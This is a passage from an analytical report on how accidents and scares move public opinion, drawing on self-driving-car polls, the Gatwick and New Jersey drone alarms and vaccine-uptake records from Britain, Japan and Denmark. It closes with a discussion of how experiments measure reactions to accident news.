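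Fear changed by 3, 15, 13, 2 and 5 points between the five other pairs of consecutive rounds that were about a year apart. The typical change (the root mean square) is about nine points, so a change over a year would have to reach about 18 points to be distinguishable from this background at the usual 95% level. The ten-point rise in 2018 took only four months, which strengthens the case that the accident caused it. If opinion wanders gradually, the typical change shrinks with the square root of the time between polls, to about five points over four months, and a ten-point rise is borderline. If the swings come from the polling itself, they are just as large over four months, and a ten-point rise is unremarkable. The crashes probably raised fear, but the series can't show by how much.

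### Two crashes in one month

AAA's polling also cannot show which crash increased distrust. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Five days later, a Tesla Model X hit a barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. CBS News' *Distrust In Self-Driving Cars On The Rise After Crashes, AAA Says* (2018) notes that the Tesla was on Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but needs the driver's attention. The Tesla was not a self-driving car in AAA's sense, though many respondents may not have known the difference.

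Millennials appeared to react most, with the share who were afraid rising from 49% to 64%, according to Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths*. But if the sample had about 300 millennials, the margin of error on that 15-point rise is about ten points, so it isn't reliably larger than the ten-point rise among all respondents.

The half-life is just as uncertain. Eight points of the ten-point shift remained nine months after the April poll, which gives a half-life of 28 months. But the margin of error on the remaining shift is about five points, so the true shift could have been three points, with a half-life of five months, or the full ten, with no decay. If the real baseline was 72%, there was no shift to decay.

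Pew's surveys can't reliably show how the Tempe crash affected public opinion. In May 2017, Pew found that 54% of Americans were worried about driverless vehicles and 56% were unwilling to ride in one. It republished those figures the week of the crash in *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*. Its next similar survey was in 2021, when Pew warned readers not to compare the two sets of figures directly because it had changed the wording.

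### A change in method

AAA's later readings may not be comparable with its earlier ones because its survey method changed. In 2018 and 2019 its interviewers telephoned people. By January 2023 it was using a panel whose members mostly answered online, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes. The share who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 25% in January 2024. People may find it easier to tick "unsure" on a screen than to volunteer it to an interviewer, which would lower the share who say they are afraid even if nobody's feelings had changed.

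Fear seems to have fallen from 73% to 66% between those two polls. Among people who gave a view, however, the share who were afraid rose from 78% to 88%, and was 82% in January 2025. The AAA series can therefore support the claim that Americans have become less afraid of self-driving cars since Tempe, or more afraid, depending on whether unsure respondents are counted.

The biggest rise in the series, larger than the one after Tempe, was not tied to a single accident. Fear rose 13 points, from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. AAA attributed the rise to high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing technology. That is possible, but such crashes had been in the news for years.

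AAA's research charity, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, runs a steadier survey. Every summer since 2019, it has shown about 2,000 people a video explaining the six levels of automation, from level 0 (warnings only) to level 5 (the car drives itself anywhere), and then asked the same questions each time. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that trust in levels 4 and 5 declined slowly, as did comfort with robotaxis, while trust in level 2, which includes Autopilot, rose.

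Fear fell 16 points between 2019 and 2022 in AAA's own poll, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's survey shows no matching recovery in trust. The Foundation's *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020* (2022) had already called the changes in attitudes over those years marginal. The two surveys cover slightly different people, since the Foundation leaves out drivers who say they understand nothing about automation. Even so, the disagreement suggests that some of the large swings in the AAA series come from how AAA asked its questions.

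The Foundation's data also include 316 drivers who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. In the first survey, 107 of them said they would be most comfortable owning a level 4 or level 5 car. Five years later, 80 did. More than half of those who had wanted full or nearly full self-driving later chose a lower level, usually 2 or 3. These drivers are not representative of the country, but their answers show the same slow drift as the full samples.

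### News of the 2016 Tesla crash

A Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Florida on 7 May 2016, but the public did not hear about it until 30 June. The consultancy AlixPartners happened to survey Americans about self-driving cars around early June, which provided a baseline from before the news. It surveyed another sample of more than 1,500 people two weeks after the news broke.

Fortune's *How the Tesla Autopilot Crash Has Affected Public Opinion on Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that after the crash, awareness of the technology had risen by about ten points, from 71–76% to 81–85%, and interest in it had fallen by about three. With 1,500 people in each poll, the margin of error on a change is about 3.6 points before weighting, so the fall in interest could be chance, but the rise in awareness is too large to be. Many Americans learned from news of the crash that self-driving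 cars existed, and few of them seem to have been put off.

The Boston Consulting Group reported similar results that July from more than 1,500 people in three countries. About 48% of Americans and 41% of Germans were willing to try a fully self-driving car, slightly fewer than in August 2015, while the Chinese figure rose from 75% to 81%. The firm concluded that opinion had not changed significantly in a year.

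The strength of the AlixPartners comparison is its short interval of six weeks. Little else is likely to have changed American views of self-driving cars in that time, so drift is a much smaller problem than in the AAA series. This evidence suggests that a fatal crash moved interest by between zero and about eight points.

### Cruise

The clearest case without a death happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later.

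AAA found that 68% of Americans feared self-driving cars in January 2023, before the accident, and 66% in January 2024, after it (Carey, *AAA*). The margin of error on the change is about six points, so fear could have risen by at most about four points. Either the accident barely raised fear, or most of the increase had faded within three and a half months.

Local opinion is harder to reconstruct. GrowSF, a campaign group that favours new technology in the city, had hired a polling firm to ask San Francisco voters whether they supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers there. GrowSF's *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023) gives the dates as 16–21 September, less than two weeks before the accident, with 458 voters. The question came up again in July 2025, with 802 voters. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares the two:

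| San Francisco voters (%) | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19 | 38 |
| Support, strongly or somewhat | 44 | 67 |
| Oppose, strongly or somewhat | 51 | 29 |
| Strongly oppose | 35 | 16 |

Support for robotaxis in the city rose 23 points after the accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The margin of error on the change is about six points, so the rise is real, but the accident is not a plausible cause. The first poll after the accident came 21 months later, so its result also reflects everything else that happened in between.

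By 2025 Cruise was gone, and for most people "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" in San Francisco meant the taxis of Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company. The same question now referred to a different operator with a different record.

The September baseline was probably also lower than usual. On 17 August, days after regulators had allowed robotaxi companies to expand in the city, a fire truck and a Cruise taxi collided at a junction, injuring the taxi's passenger (Hull, *Cruise robotaxi hits San Francisco firetruck*, 2023). GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the city's earlier scepticism to a few high-profile incidents, particularly Cruise's. If the events of that summer had lowered support, part of the 23-point rise is a recovery from that drop and not growth in enthusiasm.

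### What riding in one does

GrowSF credits the rise to familiarity. Among supporters, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and 18% praised their dependability or efficiency.

National figures seem to support this. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. InsideEVs reports that 30% of parents in areas that Waymo serves would let their children ride, compared with 12% elsewhere. But people who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride, and companies have launched in cities where they expected customers.

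If riding caused the whole gap in comfort between riders (40%) and non-riders (5%), and half of all Americans had ridden in a driverless car, the share who were extremely or very comfortable would be (40 + 5) ÷ 2, or about 22%, up from 7% now. Riding alone would not produce majorities like San Francisco's. Seeing the cars drive safely every day may matter more, since most of the city's voters share streets with them whether or not they ride.

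Los Angeles is a reason not to expect this everywhere. Waymo operates there too, but in a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 people in spring 2026, only 5% of county residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year. Driverless taxis were thought safe from crashes by 9%, the lowest figure for any means of transport in the survey. But in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft. A poll question about whether robotaxis are "safe" would mix these two kinds of safety.

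### Waymo's bad months

Waymo has had many incidents since 2025, and few fall neatly between two matching polls. Its cars drove past stopped school buses and through active police scenes. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve the cars by hand at least 63 times. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek.

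The blackout is the only incident with a usable local comparison. Afterwards, the San Francisco Chronicle surveyed 1,077 registered voters and reported, in an article reprinted by Mass Transit, that 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The 42% is not directly comparable with the 67% support in GrowSF's earlier poll, because only the Chronicle offered a middle answer. Among people who took a side, supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.3 to one in both polls. So the blackout probably had no lasting effect on the balance of opinion in San Francisco, although the people with mixed feelings could have been leaning either way.

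Nationally, a careless reader could find a large effect. These are the shares of Americans who were unwilling, unlikely or uncomfortable:

| Poll | Question | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, January 2025 | would not choose to ride in a robotaxi | 53 |
| Marist, July 2025 | not very or not at all likely to try one | 56 |
| EV Intelligence Report, August 2025 | would not ride in one | about 70 |
| Pew, February 2026 | not too or not at all comfortable riding | 71 |

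The four polls come from four organisations that asked different questions, so the 18-point rise in reluctance from the top poll to the bottom one, over thirteen months in which Waymo's troubles mounted, may not reflect a change in opinion. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports the first poll, *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (Marist Poll, 2025) the second, and *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025) the third. Molla adds that the August result was similar to the same pollster's result from the start of the summer, so the only series with two readings showed little change.

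That pollster asked again in March 2026, when 53% were unwilling to ride in a robotaxi and another 26% would not consider it under any circumstances, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (2026). The two polls appear to have offered different answer options, so little can be concluded from the combined 79% being nine points higher than in August, before the blackout. Pollsters' figures differ even on simple facts. Gallup found in October 2025 that 10% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car, and Pew found 5% four months later.

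Gallup is the better source for a like-for-like national comparison over a longer period. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* (James) compares October 2025 with 2018. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, and the share who preferred all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. Willingness to own or lease a driverless car was 19% in both polls, which were separated by seven years of crashes, recalls and expanding taxi services.

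### Two drone scares

Drones have caused national alarm without a crash. Reports of drones near the runway repeatedly closed Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, between 19 and 21 December 2018. Airlines cancelled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting about 140,000 passengers. The police never established who was responsible.

From mid-November 2024, people in New Jersey and neighbouring states reported thousands of mysterious drones at night. In December, federal agencies said the sightings they had examined were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Nobody was hurt in either case, and in New Jersey there may have been no incident beyond the public's alarm.

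A poll taken during either alarm can show how many people were worried, but without a baseline it can't show whether worry had risen or people had long been uneasy about being watched. The choice of question matters more for drones than for cars, because "drone" covers a toy, a delivery aircraft and a weapon. A Briton angrier at the Gatwick culprit could want stricter rules for hobbyists and still be happy to receive a parcel by drone.

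### What the gaps between polls hide

A tracking poll is good at showing slow drift and large changes that last. It is poor at showing a jump that fades. By the half-life formula, a poll taken t months after an accident will detect the jump only if it was originally larger than

m × 2^(t/h)

where m is the margin of error on the change and h is the half-life in months. German worry about the environment after Fukushima had a half-life of roughly two months. If opinion on self-driving cars fades at the same speed, the polls above could have detected only shifts larger than these:

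| Accident and poll | Time to first poll | Margin (points) | Smallest shift it could detect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla news, 2016 (AlixPartners) | 2 weeks | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Tempe, 2018 (AAA) | 3 weeks | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Cruise, 2023 (AAA) | 3½ months | 5.9 | 19 |
| Cruise, 2023 (GrowSF) | 21 months | 6.0 | impossible |

If the effect had a short half-life, the Cruise accident could have raised fear of self-driving cars nationwide by 15 points in October 2023 without a detectable change in AAA's January poll. In San Francisco, even a shift in everyone's opinion would have faded by July 2025. With a longer half-life of six months, AAA could have detected a shift of about nine points.

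The gaps between polls also aren't random. AAA usually polls once a year, but it ran an extra round in April 2018, within weeks of the two crashes, and none after the Cruise accident. The series therefore has a quick reading after the crashes that everyone expected to matter and a slow one after the accident with no death, so a comparison of the two will show fatal crashes moving opinion more. They may well do so, but AAA's timetable would have produced much the same result if they didn't.

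## Vaccine scares: uptake records

Health services count vaccinations all the time, whether or not a vaccine is in the news, so their records don't have the gaps that AAA's polls do. Denmark's national register, for example, records first doses of the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers, so researchers could follow all 328,779 girls born from 1997 to 2006. A full count has no sampling error, and it measures what parents did rather than what people say in a poll.

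In most vaccine scares the vaccine had done no harm. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators in every country found the illnesses blamed on the vaccine were unrelated to it. Large studies found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. The records therefore show how people reacted to reports of harm. The COVID-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson are exceptions, since both can cause a very rare and sometimes fatal kind of blood clot.

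*Uptake* is the share of eligible children who get a vaccine, usually by a set birthday. It can keep falling for years after a scare begins, so the half-lives here start from the lowest point, as they do for the Gulf oil spill.

| Vaccine | Before | Lowest | Later | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough, England | 79% (1973) | 31% (1978) | 87% (1991) | 4–5 years |
| MMR, England | just over 90% (mid-1990s) | 79.9% (2003–04) | 91.2% (2011–12) | about 5 years |
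| HPV, Japan | 72% (girls born 1994–99) | under 1% (girls born 2002) | 39% (2024) | 7–9 years |
| HPV, Denmark | 95% (2012) | 47% (2016) | 89% (2024) | 1–3 years |

German worry after Fukushima had halved within three months. Vaccine uptake figures change more slowly, partly because English statistics count children at their second birthday, many months after their parents decided. Each year's figure also covers a new set of families, who may be hearing the rumour for the first time.

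### Whooping cough in Britain

In 1974 researchers suggested that the whooping cough part of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine could damage the brain. A speaker in the House of Commons that year put the number of damaged children at 1,000 to 2,000. English uptake fell from 79% in 1973 to 31% in 1978 (Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell, 2013, *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012*).

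Most of the parents who turned away from the whooping cough vaccine had done so long before 1978. Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, lists how many children completed each vaccine every year. For every 100 who completed the polio vaccine, 90 completed the whooping cough vaccine in 1973, 81 in 1974, 51 in 1975 and 37 in 1977. About three-quarters of the fall came between 1973 and 1975.

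Uptake recovered slowly at first, then faster. It was 41% in 1980 (Hansard, 1982), about 45% in 1981 and 73% in 1987–88 (Hansard, 1990). The half-life formula fits badly, giving six years from the 1981 figure and about three from the 1987–88 figure. A simpler measure is when uptake passed 55%, halfway back to its old level. A straight line between the 1981 and 1987–88 figures puts that in 1983, five years after the low point. Uptake passed 79% around 1990, some sixteen years after the scare began.

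By then parents were also more willing to accept other vaccines, so 79% was no longer a full recovery. A better measure is the gap in uptake between the whooping cough vaccine and the diphtheria and polio vaccines. According to Hansard (1991), the gap was 47 points in 1978 (31% against 78%) and five points in 1991 (87% against 92%), which gives a half-life of four years.

Whooping cough epidemics helped raise uptake. The United Kingdom had 102,500 reported cases in the 1977–79 epidemic, and the next epidemic was larger. The US Centers for Disease Control, in *International Notes Pertussis*, attributed the first rise in uptake to the new epidemic and to reassurance from a British expert committee. The committee had reviewed a national study, which gave a preliminary estimate that the vaccine caused lasting damage in one previously healthy child in 310,000. Because such cases are so rare, the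 true figure could have been anywhere from one in 54,000 to one in 5.3 million. Researchers later found that a rare genetic disorder had caused some of the cases.

In 1990 the government began paying family doctors to reach vaccination targets. In June of that year it also moved the last dose from about ten months of age to four months, when families were still coming to clinics. Some of the rise to 92% in 1992 therefore didn't require a change in public opinion.

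### MMR in Britain

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a report on twelve children in the medical journal *The Lancet*, alleging that the MMR vaccine caused autism. The report drew heavy news coverage. English uptake had been just over 90% in the mid-1990s. According to the NHS, it was 88% in 1998–99 and fell to a low of 79.9% in 2003–04.

Uptake fell by about 11 points, less than a quarter of the whooping cough fall, and took five or six years to reach its lowest point. It recovered to 84.9% in 2008–09, 88.2% in 2009–10 and 91.2% in 2011–12 (NHS). If the baseline was 91%, uptake passed the halfway mark of about 85.5% between 2008–09 and 2009–10, which gives a half-life of just over five years from the low point. Full recovery took eight years from the low point and about fourteen from the report.

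Ten of Wakefield's co-authors retracted the claim in 2004, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, and *The Lancet* retracted the report in 2010. Parents had probably begun to return to the vaccine before the 2004 retraction, unless many of them vaccinated late. Uptake was lowest in 2003–04, and children who turned two in 2004–05 were due their first dose at about 13 months, mostly in 2003 and early 2004.

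### HPV vaccine in Japan

Japan began subsidising the HPV vaccine in 2010. In March 2013 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* described a girl who had difficulty walking and doing arithmetic after her vaccination, and other papers ran similar stories. The health ministry added the vaccine to the routine programme in April and stopped actively recommending it in June, although its expert committee had found no safety problem in May. The vaccine stayed free for girls in the target group. The ministry called the suspension temporary, according to *Overcoming HPV Vaccine Hesitancy in Japan*, but it lasted nearly nine years.

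*Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) reports uptake of 72% among girls born from 1994 to 1999, 14% among those born in 2000, 1.5% among those born in 2001 and 0.8% among those born in 2002.

Their figures also show when the recovery began. Adding the shares of girls vaccinated in the five eligible school grades in a given year gives the uptake that girls would eventually reach if that year's pace continued. It was 1% in fiscal year 2018, 3% in 2019, 16% in 2020, 38% in 2021 and 43% in 2022. Japan's fiscal year starts in April, and the ministry resumed its recommendation in April 2022, so nearly all of the rise came while the recommendation was suspended. The change in 2020 was that the ministry asked local governments to post information about the vaccine to eligible families. In November 2021 it also announced that the recommendation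 would return.

The figure for 2021 is somewhat inflated, because 20% of girls in their last year of eligibility got the vaccine that year, many of them presumably catching up. Taken at face value, it is above the halfway mark of 36%, about seven years after uptake hit bottom. The World Health Organization's figures, which Ellingson and colleagues use, put Japanese uptake at 39% in 2024, nine years after their lowest reading. In both cases, uptake was close to zero for most of the half-life.

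### HPV vaccine in Denmark

Danish newspapers began printing critical stories about the HPV vaccine in February 2013. In March 2015 the broadcaster TV2 showed a documentary about girls who believed the vaccine had made them ill, and the number of negative news articles rose from 140 in 2014 to 1,329 in 2015. Hansen, Schmidtblaicher and Brewer (2020), in *Resilience of HPV vaccine uptake in Denmark*, found that uptake fell to 84% of its earlier level in the newspaper phase, before the documentary, and to 50% in the two years after it.

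Suppli, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*, compared monthly first doses with the volume of news coverage. They found no significant relationship until June 2013. From July the correlation was −0.52, so coverage accounted for about 27% of the monthly variation in vaccinations. They concluded that other factors must have mattered too.

First doses fell from 31,669 in 2012 to 15,044 in 2016, then rose to 31,000 in 2017 and 37,124 in 2018. By that count the half-life was under a year. But many of the extra doses went to older girls whose parents had put the vaccination off. Among girls turning 12, the share who got their first dose that year was 75% in 2012, 25% in 2016 and 46% in 2018, which gives a half-life of two and a half years.

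Much of the apparent refusal of the HPV vaccine in Denmark was delay. Of Danish girls born in 2004, 42% had received a first dose by June 2017 and 79% by February 2019. Consultants had told the health authorities that 14% of the people they surveyed were unwilling to have their children vaccinated and 34% were hesitant, so the national campaign that began in May 2017 concentrated on the hesitant. It relied heavily on personal stories from women who had had cervical cancer or its precursors. Uptake recovered during the campaign, but negative coverage had also died down, and without a comparison group their effects can't be separated.

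In Denmark, 38% of parents were in doubt about the vaccine before the campaign and 16% rejected it, according to *Vaccination against HPV*. The remaining 46% is fairly close to the 2016 uptake of 47%. By 2019, only 14% of parents were in doubt and 5% rejected the vaccine. Half of those in doubt still worried about serious side effects.

### Did doubts spread to other vaccines?

Health services record each vaccine separately, so uptake records can show whether distrust of one product spreads to others. Experimenters also ask this question about AI systems.

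The British scares over the whooping cough and MMR vaccines hardly affected uptake of other vaccines. In 1978, when only 31% of English children had the whooping cough vaccine, 78% had those against diphtheria and polio. In 1998–99, 88% had MMR and about 95% had the diphtheria, tetanus and polio vaccines (*Databank. Immunisation statistics for 1998-99*). Around 2001 the figures were 87% and 94.5% (*Databank. Immunisation statistics*, 2002).

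Wells (1984), in *Childhood Vaccination*, was less sure about the whooping cough scare. Only about half of British children were getting the measles vaccine in the early 1980s, and some doctors suspected that the scare had put parents off. Wells noted that parents who had lost confidence might keep accepting familiar vaccines but refuse a newer one whose value they didn't appreciate. But there were other reasons children might miss the measles vaccine. Many parents thought measles was trivial, and the dose was due in a child's second year, when clinic visits were less frequent.

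In Denmark the HPV vaccine scare also affected girls' uptake of the second MMR dose, mainly because doctors gave the two vaccines together. Girls were due the second MMR dose and the first HPV dose at 12, and Gørtz, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *The contagious nature of a vaccine scare*, found that 91% of girls who had both by 13 got them in the same week. After the HPV vaccine arrived in 2009, girls' uptake of the second MMR dose rose to more than four points above boys'. The gap closed as the scare took hold, and by 2015 uptake was 80% for girls and 79% for boys.

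Uptake of the first MMR dose rose slightly across the same birth years, which suggests that Danish parents had not come to distrust vaccines in general. Boys' uptake of the second dose was also falling, but that decline had started before HPV vaccination began.

The damage was wider in the Philippines, where a scare over the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia made parents suspicious of vaccines that health workers gave in schools and communities. Officials and doctors interviewed for *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* recalled mothers who feared that a measles campaign was a trick to give their children Dengvaxia again. Uptake fell, and in 2019 the country lost the polio-free status it had held for twenty years.

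### Polls around the COVID-19 pauses

Governments across Europe suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 after reports of blood clots. By 16 March, 17 of the European Union's 27 members had done so, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, the EU's regulator, declared the vaccine safe and said its benefits outweighed the risks. Most countries resumed using it at once.

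A survey in Luxembourg and its border areas happened to be running from early March to mid-April. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, compared people who answered just before and just after the medicines agency's statement. Willingness to be vaccinated had been dropping steeply for days, and the statement and the vaccine's return substantially restored it. Because the two came together, it is unclear from the survey which of them reassured people.

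Opinion of the AstraZeneca vaccine itself was much worse. *'Erring on the side of rare events'?* reports a YouGov poll that spring in which 55% of Germans and 61% of French people called it unsafe. Those figures don't measure a change in opinion, since the vaccine already had a poor reputation from confusing trial results and doubts about whether it worked in older people.

The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021 and resumed it the same month. Public confidence in that vaccine fell from 52% to 37%. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* describes two large online surveys of American adults, 66% of whom had heard of the pause. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose before and during the pause and levelled off afterwards. People put off by the pause were less inclined towards all COVID-19 vaccines, not just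 Johnson & Johnson's.

The share of hesitant people among the unvaccinated can rise even if no one loses confidence. If 30 of 100 people are hesitant and 40 of the willing ones are vaccinated, then 30 of the remaining 60 are hesitant, and the share has risen from 30% to 50%.

Vaccine uptake is a better test of European opinion than what people said. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the change in uptake in countries that paused the vaccine with the change in countries that did not, the same approach as the German study of Fukushima. It found no significant difference, either for the AstraZeneca vaccine or for all COVID-19 vaccines together. But doses were still scarce in much of Europe that spring, so if one person refused a dose, someone else who was waiting could take it. The comparison could therefore have missed a real fall in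 willingness to be vaccinated.

### Does a suspension make the drop last?

Japan's experience has led many people to think that an official suspension does more lasting damage than the scare that prompted it. The cases differ too in how long the media covered the story and whether people had an alternative, which could also matter.

| Case | Did the authorities suspend use? | Media coverage | Alternative |
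|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough, Britain | No | Years, from 1974 | A diphtheria and tetanus vaccine without the whooping cough part |
| MMR, Britain | No | Years, from 1998 | Separate vaccines from private clinics |
| HPV, Japan | Stopped recommending it, 2013–22 | Years, from March 2013 | None |
| HPV, Denmark | No | February 2013 to April 2017 | None |
| AstraZeneca, Europe | Yes, in many countries, mostly for days | Intense in March 2021 | Other COVID-19 vaccines |
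| Johnson & Johnson, US | Yes, within one month | Intense in April 2021 | Other COVID-19 vaccines |

Offering an alternative to a feared vaccine seems to protect uptake of other vaccines more than it speeds recovery. Britain's expert committee advised in 1974 that children whose parents objected to the whooping cough vaccine should have a vaccine that left it out (Hansard's *Vaccination and Vaccine Damage*), which helps to explain why diphtheria uptake held up. The HPV vaccine, for which parents had no substitute, has both the longest and the shortest half-lives.

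Vaccine uptake tends to recover more slowly after scares that get longer media coverage, though the influence could run both ways, because falling uptake is itself news. A short burst of coverage may have little effect. Gørtz and colleagues note that a wave of negative MMR stories in Denmark did not lower uptake, perhaps because it was brief or because Danes saw the problem as a British one.

The HPV scares are a fairer test of the suspension claim because they involve the same vaccine in the same decade. The half-lives in the next table come from applying the formula to the lowest reading and the 2024 reading that Ellingson and colleagues report.

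| Country | Recommendation suspended? | Before (%) | Lowest (%) | 2024 (%) | Half-life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | No | 95 | 47 (2016) | 89 | 3 |
| Ireland | No | over 85 | 55 (2016) | 73 | 6 |
| Colombia | No | 98 | 6 (2016) | 60 | 6 |
| Japan | Yes | 72 | 0 (2015) | 39 | 8 |

Japan recovered most slowly, as expected under the claim, but Colombia's uptake fell almost as low without any suspension. In 2014 more than 500 girls in the Colombian town of Carmen de Bolívar fell ill with fainting and breathlessness, which the national health institute attributed to psychological causes. Recovery times in Japan and Colombia differ by two years, while those in Colombia and Denmark, neither of which suspended the vaccine, differ by more than three.

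Vaccine uptake after a scare may depend more on how fast officials respond than on whether they suspend use. In 2014, girls in two Brazilian states reported similar symptoms after receiving the HPV vaccine. In São Paulo, neurologists and psychiatrists investigated promptly and found no link, and long-term uptake there was unaffected. In Acre, the health ministry did not commission an investigation until 2019 and ran no campaign, and uptake fell from 100% in 2015 to 42% in 2023. Brazil recommended the vaccine throughout.

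West Germany withdrew its general recommendation of the whooping cough vaccine in 1974 and did not restore it until 1991. *The epidemiology of pertussis in Germany* reports that uptake in the meantime was between 2% and 20% in the north and between 50% and 60% in the south. The article also implies that Britain withdrew its recommendation, but the British committee kept recommending the vaccine throughout. Uptake in Britain was over 75% by 1988, much higher than in northern Germany, which supports the claim that keeping the recommendation helped. But southern Germany had the same national advice as the north and several times the uptake, so local doctors and habits must have mattered a lot too.

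A suspension with no end date prolongs a drop in uptake, probably in part because families stop getting reminders, as the effect of Japan's letters suggests. A pause of days or weeks that ends with a clear announcement has no visible lasting effect in the European data. Scares can also cause deep, long drops without a suspension. Authorities may be more likely to suspend a vaccine when the public is already alarmed, and in Japan the suspension came only three months after the first newspaper story, so the annual figures cannot separate the effect of the suspension from that of the news coverage.

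### What uptake leaves out

Between 2014 and 2022, MMR uptake fell by 8.9 points from its peak in the most deprived quarter of English local authorities and by 2.4 points in the least deprived, according to *COVID-19 and regional inequalities in childhood vaccination uptake in England*. English uptake had begun to decline after 2017 (*Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*), with no new scare on the scale of 1998. The decline alone is not evidence of a loss of trust, because families can also miss a vaccine when they cannot get to a clinic.

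Supply can also affect uptake figures. Danish HPV vaccinations lagged in September and October 2017 and jumped in November, the month Denmark switched to a version that covers nine types of the virus. Some doctors and families were probably waiting for it. In Britain, some parents who refused MMR paid for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, and their children appear as unprotected in the MMR figures.

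Uptake can also stay high among people who distrust a vaccine. In the autumn of 1981, 97% of American children entering school had proof of immunity to measles, while just over half of British children had received the measles vaccine. Wells credited the difference largely to American laws that required the proof. East Germany made the whooping cough vaccine compulsory and had uptake above 90% in the 1980s, when no more than 20% of children in northern West Germany had received it. If East German parents had heard the same alarming reports as West German parents, they would have had little chance to act on them, and the uptake record would not have shown a scare.

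## Experiments on how people react to accident news

Polls and vaccination records rarely show how much of a change an accident caused, because there is usually no comparison group of people who haven't heard about it. The German panel was an exception because about half of its interviews happened to take place before the Fukushima accident. Experimenters create a comparison group deliberately by describing an accident to some people and not to others.

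An experiment also doesn't need an earlier poll as a baseline. This matters most for AI, where the lack of high-quality tracking studies is one of the main gaps in public opinion research listed in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025).

### Random assignment

In a typical experiment, several hundred people open an online questionnaire and the software sorts them into groups by lottery. One group reads a short account of an accident, while the other reads a similar text with no accident in it. Everyone then answers the same questions. Since only chance decided who read what, the groups should be alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, and

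effect of the report = average answer of readers − average answer of non-readers

Both groups answer at the same time, so drift in opinion cancels out, but sampling error remains. On a scale from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 150 people is about 0.34 points.

Experimenters often divide the difference by the standard deviation and call the result *d*, which allows comparisons between different scales. It is easier to read as a probability. Pick one person at random from each group, and the chance that the one from the higher-scoring group gave the higher answer is

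chance = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of zero gives 50%, a d of 0.35 gives 60% and a d of 0.8 gives 71%. Even an effect that psychologists call large leaves the two groups overlapping a great deal.

Experiments gain this precision by giving up realism. Participants are paid to read the text and give their opinion a minute or two later. News of a real accident competes for attention with other news and entertainment, and many people see only the headline or miss the story altogether. Those who follow it see it repeatedly for days, along with the company's apology and their friends' opinions. An experiment therefore overstates how many people react, and may understate how strongly the most attentive ones do.

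Such an experiment can also fail when the accident is already famous, because participants who weren't shown the account know about it too. If an account would move people new to the story by ten points, but 40% of participants already know the story and don't react to hearing it again, the measured effect is only six points. An experiment on Three Mile Island in late April 1979 would have found almost no effect, since nearly every American already knew about the accident. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by inventing an accident or picking an obscure one.

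### One failure and every other AI

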